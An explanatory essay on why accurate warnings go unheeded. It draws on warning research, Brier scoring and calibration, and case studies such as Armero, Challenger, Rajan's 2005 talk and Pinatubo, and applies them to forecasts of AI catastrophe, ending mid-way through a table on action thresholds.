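# AI warnings that are accurate but not acted on: credibility, trust and the duties of forecasters

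## What a warning is and where it can fail

A forecast states how likely an event is, by a given date and under stated conditions. "There is a 30% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow" is a forecast. A warning is a forecast of harm, addressed to people who could reduce that harm and meant to inform what they do. A river engineer who phones the farmers downstream to say that the water will probably cover the lower fields by midnight is giving a warning, because the farmers can still move their sheep.

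The person who sees a danger is usually not the person who can act on it. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and divided warning into three parts. Scientists detect a hazard and predict its course, officials interpret the prediction and decide whether to warn, and the public responds. When a river threatens an American town, a mayor or county executive usually decides whether to advise people to leave, and the hydrologist who forecast the flood has no say in that decision.

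Most forecasters and safety researchers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) can publish an estimate, testify to a legislature or resign in protest, but they cannot slow a project or pass a law themselves. They control only what they say, when they say it and how they behave beforehand. So a warning can be correct and still change nothing, and inaction alone does not show whether the warner or the audience was at fault.

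### The steps a warning has to pass

Someone has to issue the warning, it has to arrive, and the audience has to understand it, believe it and act on it. Each of these fails in ordinary life:

- Nobody issues it: a tenant smells gas on the stairs and keeps quiet so as not to make a fuss.
- It does not arrive: the notice about tomorrow's water cut goes into the recycling with the pizza menus.
- The reader misunderstands it: a walker takes "high water 16:00" to be the time when the causeway is safe to cross.
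- The hearer does not believe it: a driver sees the oil light come on and decides that the sensor is faulty.
- The hearer believes it and does not act: a homeowner accepts that the roof will leak this winter and has no money for a new one.

A warning can fail even when no single step goes badly wrong. Suppose four in five of the people who reach each of the four steps after a warning is issued complete that step. Then 41% of people (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) act on the warning.

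Mileti and Sorensen's own list starts once the warning is out and is slightly more detailed. People hear a warning, understand it, believe it, personalise it, decide what to do, and look for confirmation along the way. They may fail to hear it for physical reasons, such as being out of range of the siren, or psychological ones, such as a habit of not really listening to the television. Mileti and Sorensen use "understanding" to mean whatever meaning the hearer attaches to the message, correct or not. One person hears "flood" and pictures a wall of water, while another pictures water around the ankles. Some people take a 50% probability to mean that the event is certain, and others that it is unlikely. People whose job is to use warnings also interpret them differently. When Argentina's National Meteorological Service gave a group of decision-makers the same written weather warning and asked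 each of them to draw it on a map of the country, they produced very different maps.

Personalising comes between belief and action. A resident may believe that the river will flood the town but not that it will flood their own house. People may seek confirmation at any point, because hardly anybody acts on a first message alone. Mileti and Sorensen explain that telephone lines jam after an emergency warning mainly because people ring friends and relatives to ask what they make of it. Disaster researchers call this checking "milling", and the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) concluded that it occurs whatever the hazard, the technology or the source. Some delay between a warning and a response is therefore normal, and people who have not yet acted may still be deciding what to do.

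Mileti and Sorensen note that people may go through these steps in different orders and can respond without completing every one. For example, someone may leave simply because all their neighbours are leaving. The multiplication above is therefore only a rough picture.

### Disbelief, and belief without action

People may stay home after a flood warning because they don't believe it or because they have no way to leave. An observer who sees only that they stayed can't tell which, but the reason affects what would help them. Better evidence might persuade someone who doubts the forecast, but it won't help someone who believes it and has no car.

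After floods in Somalia in late 2023, BBC Media Action, the BBC's international development charity, asked people affected in Baidoa and Mogadishu, including displaced people in camps, whether they had received warnings and what they had done in response. According to PreventionWeb's *Why disaster risk communication?*, nearly all of them had received warnings through social media, radio or television, and most found the warnings relevant and timely. Much of the advice was plain: to boil drinking water, stay out of floodwater, unplug electrical appliances and, in the worst cases, evacuate, but most of these people did not follow it.

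Some of them believed that only God could know the weather. One father in Mogadishu had thought that people talking about the coming rain were committing a sin, and had not known that a science of weather forecasting existed. Others distrusted the information. In both groups, the warning failed because people did not believe it. But people also said that they feared for their safety if they left their settlement, or lacked the resources to follow the advice, and better evidence about the rain would have solved neither problem. PreventionWeb lists these reasons without saying how many people gave each, so the case shows that both kinds of failure occurred but not which was more common. The reasons can also overlap, since someone with no money for transport may have doubted the forecast as well.

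Mileti and Sorensen argue that people generally do what they think is best for them, and that inaction that looks irrational to an expert usually makes sense to the person who was warned. They also point out that people may decide to act and then be unable to, as when a family resolves to evacuate but cannot find the pet. COMET's *Social Context*, a training lesson for people who issue public warnings, likewise emphasizes whether the recommended action is realistic for the individual. A person may also believe a warning of a 10% risk, be able to act on it, and reasonably decline because the risk is below their action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worthwhile for them.

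### Credibility and trust

Whether people believe a warning depends partly on who gives it. Credibility is how competent and honest an audience considers a source to be on the subject. Trust is willingness to rely on a source's word without being able to check it. The two often go together, but a homeowner may find a roofer credible and still withhold trust by insisting on seeing the rotten beam before paying.

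COMET lists three traits that make a source's message more credible: how well people know the source, whether they see it as official, and its personal or professional standing. People can judge all three in a few seconds, which is presumably why they use them, but none of the three shows how accurate the source's past forecasts were.

People warned of a flood or storm can partly check the warning themselves, by looking at the sky or calling a cousin who lives upriver. The less they can check, the more they have to rely on trust, which takes time to build. PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?* says that institutions cannot build trust in the middle of a crisis, and that it grows out of regular, two-way communication beforehand. This is practical advice, not a measured result, but it fits the Somali case, where some people received the forecast with no prior idea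 of what forecasting was.

### What one outcome can show

A false alarm, meaning a warning after which the harm does not occur, does not show that the forecaster was wrong. Suppose she warns of a 10% chance that the river will flood the town this spring. If 10% is the right figure, about nine in ten such warnings will be false alarms.

A single outcome provides some evidence about a forecast. If a second forecaster had put the chance of a flood at 1%, a flood would favour the first forecaster's 10% by ten to one. A year without a flood would favour the 1% forecast by only 0.99 to 0.90, or about 1.1 to one. When a warning concerns an unlikely event, most years pass without it, so the audience usually learns very little about whether the warning was sound.

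People can check a set of forecasts for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happens. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of specialists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, calls this match "reliability" and notes that a single probability forecast is generally difficult to verify. A small set of forecasts can also mislead. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent 10% warnings, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the forecaster may then wrongly seem alarmist.

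The usual way of putting a number on such a record comes from Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. He was worried about forecasters who "play the system", that is, who state whatever will earn the best mark and not what they think will happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. For a yes/no event its common modern form is

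(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Stated probability | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

A single score mostly reflects how the event turned out. The same 10% judgement scores 0.01 in a dry spring and 0.81 in a wet one. A forecaster should therefore be judged by her average over many forecasts. If she says 10% on ten occasions and the event happens once, her average is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. If she had said 90% each time, it would have been 0.73.

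The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate or understate a risk. If the true chance of the event is q and she states p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she states the true chance. If she inflates a 10% risk to 50% to get attention, her expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25.

Calibration is only part of a forecaster's skill. A better forecaster also gives high probabilities when rain is coming and low ones when it is not. Brier's example of ten actual forecasts shows the difference. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. (His original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.) A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those occasions but would have scored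 0.42, which is much worse.

The score has a further weakness for rare disasters. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research cautions that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to score well with no real skill. Suppose a flood comes one year in a hundred. Someone who says 0% every year averages 0.01 over the century, and a calibrated forecaster who says 1% every year averages 0.0099. In each of the 99 years without a flood, the person who says 0% gets a perfect score and the calibrated forecaster does not. A track record scored this way is therefore least helpful for judging warnings of rare disasters, which is where an audience would most like to have one.

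A forecast can be accurate without being useful. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it helps someone make a better decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, since nobody's plans depend on it. An accurate warning that nobody heeds also has quality without value, although it could have changed somebody's plans.

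### Cassandra and the AI warnings

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan priestess Cassandra the gift of true prophecy. When she refused him, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She warned the Trojans that Greek soldiers were hiding inside the wooden horse, and they ignored her.

Readers of the Cassandra myth know that she is always right, so the Trojans look foolish for doubting her. No real forecaster is always right. A real audience hears from many forecasters, some of whom are wrong, and often has no track record to check, so disbelief is sometimes the correct response.

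Warnings about AI give their audience less evidence to judge them by than flood warnings do. The harms they describe are severe, and in some warnings include human extinction. Informed people disagree about how likely these harms are, and most have no precedent, so nobody can count past cases the way a hydrologist counts floods. Forecasters can still build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as when an AI system will pass a given test, and Brier scores can separate good forecasters from bad ones on those questions. But a high score there does not establish that a forecaster is also good at forecasting catastrophe, which is much harder to assess.

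## Ignored warnings in history and what can be learned from them

People who warn of an unprecedented catastrophe have no track record of predicting one, so they often cite experts who correctly predicted past disasters but failed to persuade anyone in charge to act. Three well-documented cases are a volcanic eruption, a space shuttle launch and a financial crisis, and the warning failed at a different point in each.

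### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, erupted on the night of 13 November 1985. The eruption melted some of the ice, and the water poured down the river valleys, picking up soil and rock until it became a lahar, or volcanic mudflow. The mud reached the town of Armero some time after 11 p.m. and killed an estimated 22,000 people there. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), which Dennis Mileti and three colleagues wrote after visiting Colombia, reconstructs what people knew beforehand and what they did that night.

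Geologists had been worried about Nevado del Ruiz for months. Climbers began to report earthquakes and plumes of gas in late 1984. John Tomblin of the United Nations Disaster Relief Organization inspected the volcano in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a risk map and an evacuation plan. By August the new seismographs were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day, and INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological institute, noted that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about a quarter of the time. It finished a preliminary risk map on 7 October and a revised one in November. Both showed mud covering all of Armero. The report with the first map put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if the volcano erupted. In 1845 a mudflow had killed 1,000 people and crossed the ground where Armero later stood.

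The geologists knew where the mud would go, but INGEOMINAS said it could not predict the date, and a party that climbed to the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion.

Not everyone accepted the map. *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of the study, reports that members of the Colombian Congress and officials in Armero thought the risk was smaller than the geologists did, and that some of them feared people would panic if they heard about it. Congress criticised INGEOMINAS and the Civil Defence for work that might scare the public, although the study team found no evidence that it had scared anyone. Thousands of leaflets went out, but they said little about what a mudflow was like, and the team could not establish how many people had received one.

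On 13 November the volcano threw up a column of ash at about 3 p.m. The regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m. in Ibagué, the state capital, and named the towns that should prepare to evacuate. According to some reports, the Red Cross in Ibagué radioed its Armero office at about 7.30 p.m. and ordered an evacuation, which local officials were to carry out. The National Research Council found no reports of a systematic effort to warn the residents. Ash had stopped falling, a priest had reassured people at the six o'clock mass, and a storm was knocking out the electricity. The main eruption began just after 9 p.m. The regional director of civil defence tried to radio an evacuation order at about 9.45 p.m. but could not get through.

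Local officials in Armero may have had up to an hour and 45 minutes to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. According to the study, however, an earlier evacuation order probably would not have worked, because people would have been told to go out into the dark and rain when nobody could properly explain why. The reason became clear only when observers saw the mud in the rivers, and by then radio contact with the town was failing.

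The warning failed mainly because it did not arrive, but also because it was misunderstood. People who did reach the mayor of Armero described the danger as mud, and he reportedly pictured something slow that would leave plenty of time. By some accounts, when the flow swept him away he was saying over his ham radio that he did not think there was much danger. Many witnesses died and the surviving accounts disagree in places, so the details are less certain than the general outline.

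### The Challenger launch, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings in each joint had to move into place and seal a gap within a fraction of a second of ignition. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared the difference to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

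The day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the pad. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight came back with blackened grease behind the first seal, which meant that hot gas had got past it. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center by telephone that they would not recommend a launch below 53°F. When someone asked Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he could not, although he had been trying to get better data since October. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to be the explanation.

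George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its staff left the call for a discussion meant to last five minutes, but it took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager present then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reviewed the matter, and Thiokol changed its recommendation.

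Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening its staff were instead trying to prove that the motor would fail, which nobody could have done. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, got Boisjoly to agree that such a proof would have been false, since most of the seals did hold. The engineers had good grounds for thinking the launch was much riskier than usual, but Marshall was asking for certainty that the motor would fail.

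Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, had the final say. They did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, or that Marshall had put a formal launch constraint on the joint in 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, told the Commission that he had decided not to pass the concern up to them. He and his deputy, Judson Lovingood, had understood Thiokol differently on an earlier call that afternoon. Lovingood thought it was recommending a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions.

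The engineers had stronger evidence than they used. They compared only flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage, and among those there was no obvious link with temperature. The Commission added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had damaged O-rings, and of the four flights at 63°F or below, all four did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

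(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300.

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's account of managers who failed to inform their superiors has dominated discussion of the accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely, and that nobody at Marshall had knowingly gambled with lives. On her account, the engineers who gave the warning on the night before the launch had to argue against years of joint decisions to fly, many of which they had supported.

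### Rajan's warning about finance, 2005

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at the annual central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The conference celebrated Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as head of the US Federal Reserve. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, said that the changes in finance Greenspan had presided over might have made the financial system more dangerous.

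He argued that fund managers' pay gives them a reason to take risks, especially ones investors can't see, because they gain more from high returns than they lose from low ones. Tail risks, which rarely cause a loss but cause a very large one when they do, are the easiest to hide. Suppose a manager guarantees someone else's debt for a fee of $1 million a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that he has to pay out $30 million. On average he loses half a million dollars a year. But he has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of getting through five years without a payout, and during those years he looks like an excellent investor. Managers also tend to copy one another, since few investors will sack someone who lost money along with everybody else.

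Rajan also noted that banks were selling many of their loans but keeping the riskiest slice, and that by standard measures they seemed no safer than before and perhaps less safe. He doubted that they could again supply cash to other institutions in a crisis, as they had in 1998. He concluded that there might be a "greater (albeit still small)" probability of a "catastrophic meltdown", and said that nobody would know whether the worry was serious until something tested the system. He proposed, among other things, that top managers should keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

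When Raghuram Rajan warned of growing financial risk at the 2005 Jackson Hole conference, he met some scorn, but also a detailed reply the same morning from Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve. In the transcript from the Kansas City Fed (2005), which hosted the conference, Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, calls the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided". Popular retellings make the audience sound merely foolish. In The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026), an elite crowd dismisses Rajan because times are good.

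Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, agreed that individual investors might be taking more risk but denied that this endangered the whole system. He pointed out that output and inflation had been unusually steady for twenty years, and that lenders had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices collapsed and defaults rose. Japan, which still relied on old-fashioned banks, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any rich country in the previous fifteen years. He expected large institutions to discipline their own managers over pay and thought that firms would easily evade regulation. He recalled that a 1993 tax change had encouraged firms to pay executives in stock options, which some people blamed for later scandals.

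These were serious arguments, although Rajan had anticipated one of the most important. He had said in his talk that surviving a fall in share prices did not show that the system would survive a credit shock, which is what it faced in 2007 and 2008.

Rajan's audience understood his warning, but influential people did not believe it, and no one person was responsible for acting on it. Even his employer, the IMF, did little. SBS's *IMF 'ignored warnings on coming crisis'*, a news report on the findings of the IMF's internal watchdog, says there was no follow-up. The watchdog's evaluation, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Independent Evaluation Office, 2011), blamed groupthink, a culture that discouraged dissent, and a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely.

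Rajan's accuracy is hard to judge because he gave no date or number and mentioned mortgages, where the crisis began, only in passing. Suppose he meant a 5% chance of a meltdown within five years and Kohn would have said 1%. The crisis was then five times as likely on Rajan's estimate as on Kohn's, which is evidence for Rajan's view but not proof. His reasoning about pay would have been just as good if no crisis had come, but few people would remember the talk.

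### A warning people acted on: Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions broke out on its flank on 2 April 1991. Volcanologists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology and the US Geological Survey monitored the volcano and published a scale of five alert levels. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 meant that one was possible within 24 hours. They also showed officials and residents a film of what volcanic flows do to people and buildings. Tens of thousands of people left. On 10 June the US Air Force moved about 14,500 people out of nearby Clark Air Base, and on 15 June Pinatubo produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century. Several hundred people died, many of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. The two agencies later estimated that the forecasts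 had saved at least 5,000 lives.

Pinatubo differed from Armero partly in how people gave the warning. The mayor of Armero had to imagine a lahar from the word "mud", while officials around Pinatubo had seen volcanic flows on film. They also had an alert scale that showed how soon they might have to move, so they could prepare before they had to decide. And the commander of an air base can order an evacuation and expect people to go.

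Pinatubo's activity also helped to persuade sceptics, because it built up over ten weeks and they could see eruptions in the last few days. At Ruiz the summit looked unremarkable the day before the eruption. Chris Newhall and Raymundo Punongbayan, who led the American and Philippine scientists at Pinatubo, later wrote that they had succeeded narrowly. If the volcano had erupted a few weeks earlier, people would have been unprepared, and if it had erupted a few weeks later, the scientists might have lost their credibility. Two eruptions are too few to show how much of the difference was due to the film, the alert scale, the air force or luck.

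### Clarke and Eddy's four questions

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, tried to draw a general method from cases like these. Their book *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017) covers, among others, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They call an expert whose accurate warning goes unheeded a "Cassandra", and they score a warning on what they call the Cassandra coefficient, which has four parts. Clarke explains them in a talk for Big Think:

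- **The warner.** A likely Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data, has usually never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm.
- **The decision-makers.** They may have their own agenda or lack the training to follow the argument, and sometimes nobody is clearly in charge. Harry Markopolos took his calculations about Madoff to the US financial regulator six times, and the lawyers there did not follow them.
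- **The predicted event.** People resist a warning more if the event is complicated, has never happened before, sounds outlandish or would require enormous changes.
- **The critics.** They may show what is wrong with the warner's data, or they may dismiss the warning without engaging with it, which Clarke takes to be a sign that the warner could be right.

Clarke also has a simpler test. At an event described in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, and that none can.

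Clarke and Eddy then applied their scheme to warnings they thought the world was neglecting in 2017. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke lists these as artificial intelligence, gene editing, nuclear proliferation, asteroid impacts, internet-connected devices and antibiotic-resistant disease. Their possible Cassandra for AI was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. In a commentary for the technology site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy recall that the Challenger engineers' warnings were correct but had no effect, and ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern Cassandra.

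The scheme confuses whether people will ignore a warning with whether it is true. People easily dismiss the risk of an event that has never happened before, whether the danger is real or imaginary. Action is also less likely when there is no clear decision-maker, but that doesn't affect whether a predicted asteroid strike will happen.

Rajan's case also fits the scheme badly. His most careful critic argued from evidence about output, lending and Japan rather than dismissing him. Under Clarke's fourth question, that should have counted against the warning, but the crisis still happened.

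In the telephone conference before the Challenger launch, Marshall wanted the engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail. Clarke's "prove me wrong" test has the same fault in reverse, because it requires critics to prove that the disaster won't happen. Neither side can usually prove its case when the event is rare, so it is more useful to ask how likely the event is.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, written by a blogger who picks shares for a living, says that thousands of competent people warn that something is wrong with one company or another, and that the true warnings look much like the mistaken ones. When the reviewer tried the book's method on the warnings about Madoff, the warner scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning itself and its critics low. Those scores would have given the case a fairly low priority, although Madoff really was a fraud. For other warnings,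 the method gave only a "maybe". The reviewer also complains that the book praises warners who rely on data but relies mostly on anecdotes itself, and that it spends little time on warnings that failed, such as the forecast of mass famine from the 1970s onwards and the Y2K computer bug, though Y2K may have done little damage partly because programmers fixed the bug.

The reviewer admits that some of these scores are matters of taste. The complaint about failed warnings is more serious, because changing the scores cannot fix a sample that omits most of those warnings.

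### The selection problem

Clarke opens an essay in the *Pennsylvania Gazette* by asking whether the reader has noticed how often an investigation after a disaster finds an expert who saw it coming. This is to be expected, because investigations start from a disaster and work backwards, so any warning of it that they find is bound to be a true one. Nobody opens an inquiry when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, so investigations leave out the false warnings.

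Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are true and 990 are false, and decision-makers cannot tell them apart and ignore 90% of each kind.

| | True warnings | False warnings | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 9 | 891 | 9 of 900, or 1% |
| Heeded | 1 | 99 | 1 of 100, or 1% |

In a hypothetical case, people ignore warnings from 900 experts, nine of whom turn out to be right. An investigator who starts from the disasters finds only those nine, because no disaster followed the other 891 warnings. The investigator therefore concludes that ignored experts tend to be right, when 99% of them were wrong. The investigator may also miss a tenth accurate warning, because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

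Some experts in the past were right even though people ignored them, so experts whom people ignore today may be right too. This history is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a minister's lack of interest refutes a warning. But it gives no reason to raise the probability that the warning is true. In the example, a warning that has a 1% chance of being true before anyone responds still has a 1% chance after everyone has ignored it.

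The argument also fails with different numbers. Suppose Apollo's curse were real and decision-makers ignored all ten true warnings and 90% of the false ones. Only 10 of the 901 ignored warnings, or 1.1%, would be true. If decision-makers had some judgement and ignored only half of the true warnings, the figure would be 5 of 896, or 0.6%, and being ignored would be slight evidence that a warning is false.

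A reader who commented on Clarke's essay made much the same point. Someone could start a blog for every large city in the world and predict an economic slump in each. A few of the blogs would be right, but that would not make their author a genius.

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for warnings in general, let alone for warnings about AI. A warning backed by good evidence can be far more likely to be true than the average one. The Thiokol engineers, for instance, were worth listening to because they had photographs of soot from a cold flight.

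Clarke and Eddy's traits could in principle also help pick out true warnings. Suppose that eight of the ten true warnings come from data-driven experts with no history of crying disaster, and so do 198 of the 990 false ones, or one in five. Then 8 of the 206 warnings with these traits are true, or about 4%. These warnings would be nearly four times as likely to be true as warnings in general, but 96% of them would still be false. Famous disasters provide examples only of the true warnings with these traits, so to find the real numbers, researchers would have to collect warnings as people issue them and follow up all of them, including the dull ones.

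The Challenger engineers made a small version of this mistake. They looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and saw no effect of temperature. The effect appeared only when the Commission added the flights without damage.

### Hindsight, signals and noise

Even for a single disaster, it is hard to judge fairly what people should have seen, because once we know how something turned out, we overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four ways it might have ended. He told some groups which ending had happened, giving each a different answer, and then asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, even when he asked them to answer as if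 they did not know.

Hindsight bias differs from outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result, but the two reinforce each other. A reader who knows that Challenger exploded finds Boisjoly's charts damning and the managers reckless. On the night the managers made their decision, all 24 earlier flights had returned safely. The Commission concluded that the top officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. That may well be right, but the Commission's members already knew about the explosion. The IMF's evaluators were careful about this. They accepted that the IMF had not foreseen the crisis and said they would judge it on whether it had identified and reported the growing risks.

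Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, made a similar argument about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in 1941. Her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) borrows the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to the actual danger, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points to something else. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington had plenty of signs that war was near, but many of these pointed to Southeast Asia, the Philippines or the Soviet Union. Historians could pick out the signals for Hawaii after the attack because they knew which ones to look for.

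The army commander in Hawaii received a warning ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor that hostilities were possible at any moment. He believed the warning and acted on it, but he thought the main threat was sabotage by people on the islands. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

The political scientist Richard Betts took the argument further in a 1978 article subtitled *Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. After surprise attacks, investigators usually find that somebody had collected the right information, and often that an analyst had understood it. Most often, the warning failed because leaders received the analysis but could not fit it with what they already believed. Evidence of an attack is nearly always ambiguous, so a government that responds to more true warnings will also respond to more false ones,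 and each response takes money and attention and may itself provoke an enemy. Appointing official devil's advocates doesn't solve the problem, because people soon treat their objections as a ritual. Betts concluded that reforms can reduce failures slightly and that governments should also plan for being surprised.

This rather gloomy conclusion fits some cases better than others. It describes the reception of Rajan's talk well, because the evidence was mixed and a sensible central banker could have read it either way. It fits the last hour at Armero badly. By then the evidence was clear, because people upstream could see and hear the mud, but the town had no working way to tell everybody.

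### Using the cases to find weak points

Case studies cannot establish how often ignored experts are right, but they are good evidence of how warnings fail, because one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. A single volcanic eruption, for instance, can show that an evacuation plan is unreliable if it depends on one radio link that needs mains electricity.

Organisations can look for such faults before a disaster without first deciding whether the current warning is true. A space agency can ask whether an engineer's objection would reach the person who approves the launch, and who could block the objection on the way. It can also check which side has to prove its case, since Lund noticed only days later that the burden of proof had switched. For a town below a volcano, the best check is a drill. The mud reached Armero two days before a meeting planned for 15 November, at which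 the regional emergency committee was to settle, among other things, how local officials would pass a warning on to residents.

Faults can go unrepaired even after someone has spotted them. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted that earlier reviews had already flagged many of the weaknesses it found. Clarke and Eddy want a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no other part of government is handling. Even the sceptical reviewer thought this cheap enough to be worth trying, but saw little sign that it would make much difference. People would have somewhere to take their warnings, but the office would still have to sort the ten true warnings from the 990 false ones.

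Colombia fixed some of the problems. It built a network of volcano observatories with foreign help, and when Nevado del Ruiz showed unrest again in 1989, a new monitoring station detected it. According to Eos, the geological survey began publishing daily updates, and on 30 August told local people that an eruption was imminent and they needed to evacuate.

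## When a warning is worth giving, and why experts withhold it

A geologist who is sure that a volcano is about to erupt can easily decide whether to warn people. The decision is harder when the danger will probably not materialise. An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% expects to look wrong nineteen times in twenty. Whether she should speak depends on how burdensome a precaution would be and how much harm it would prevent, and by that test many unlikely dangers deserve a warning. Experts may still keep quiet about them, partly because a false alarm harms them personally.

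### The action threshold

Suppose a farmer has sheep on low fields beside a river. The chance of a flood is p, and a flood would cost him L if he did nothing. Moving the sheep costs C and would prevent a share e of that loss.

If he leaves the sheep where they are, he expects to lose pL. If he moves them, he pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Moving them is the cheaper choice when

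C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is his action threshold. If moving the flock costs £200, a flood would drown £10,000 worth of sheep, and moving them would save 80% of that, his threshold is 200/(0.8 × 10,000), or 2.5%. He should move them on a 3% forecast, although the fields will stay dry 97 times in 100.

People easily forget e, the share of the loss that acting on a warning can prevent. If the warning comes so late that the farmer can save only a tenth of the flock, his threshold for acting rises to 20%. If he can save only one sheep in a hundred, it rises to 200%, so no forecast could justify the effort.

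Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, apply the same rule to a fully effective precaution, so e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. Their model also includes people who dislike risk and so will pay for protection at lower probabilities.

The formula works only if all expenses and harms are measured in the same unit, and C has to include any harm the precaution does. It is least helpful for the largest dangers. If L is human extinction, the threshold is close to zero, and someone could use the formula to defend nearly any precaution against nearly any catastrophe, including precautions that conflict with each other. The answer then depends on very small values of p and e, which nobody can measure well.

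### How many false alarms a wolf is worth

Suppose that losing a flock is 100 times as bad for a shepherd as going out at night for nothing, and that going out always saves the flock. His threshold for going out is then a 1% chance of a wolf. If he always goes out at exactly that chance, he will have an average of 99 false alarms for every real wolf. Those 100 disturbed nights are as bad for him as losing the flock, so he is no better or worse off than if he had stayed in bed. With fewer than 99 false alarms per wolf, he is better off going out.

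The boy in Aesop's fable was lying, but people now say "crying wolf" of anyone whose alarm comes to nothing. An honest shepherd who accurately warns of a 5% chance of a wolf is therefore accused of the same thing as the liar. Some people who worry about AI seem to have concluded that they will get only one chance to raise an alarm and should save it for an undeniable danger. A shepherd for whom a 1% chance of a wolf justifies a warning would lose many sheep if he waited until the danger was undeniable.

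But the shepherd may need help from his neighbours, who have less to lose:

| | Cost of turning out | Loss if the wolf gets the sheep | Threshold | Expected saving at 5% |
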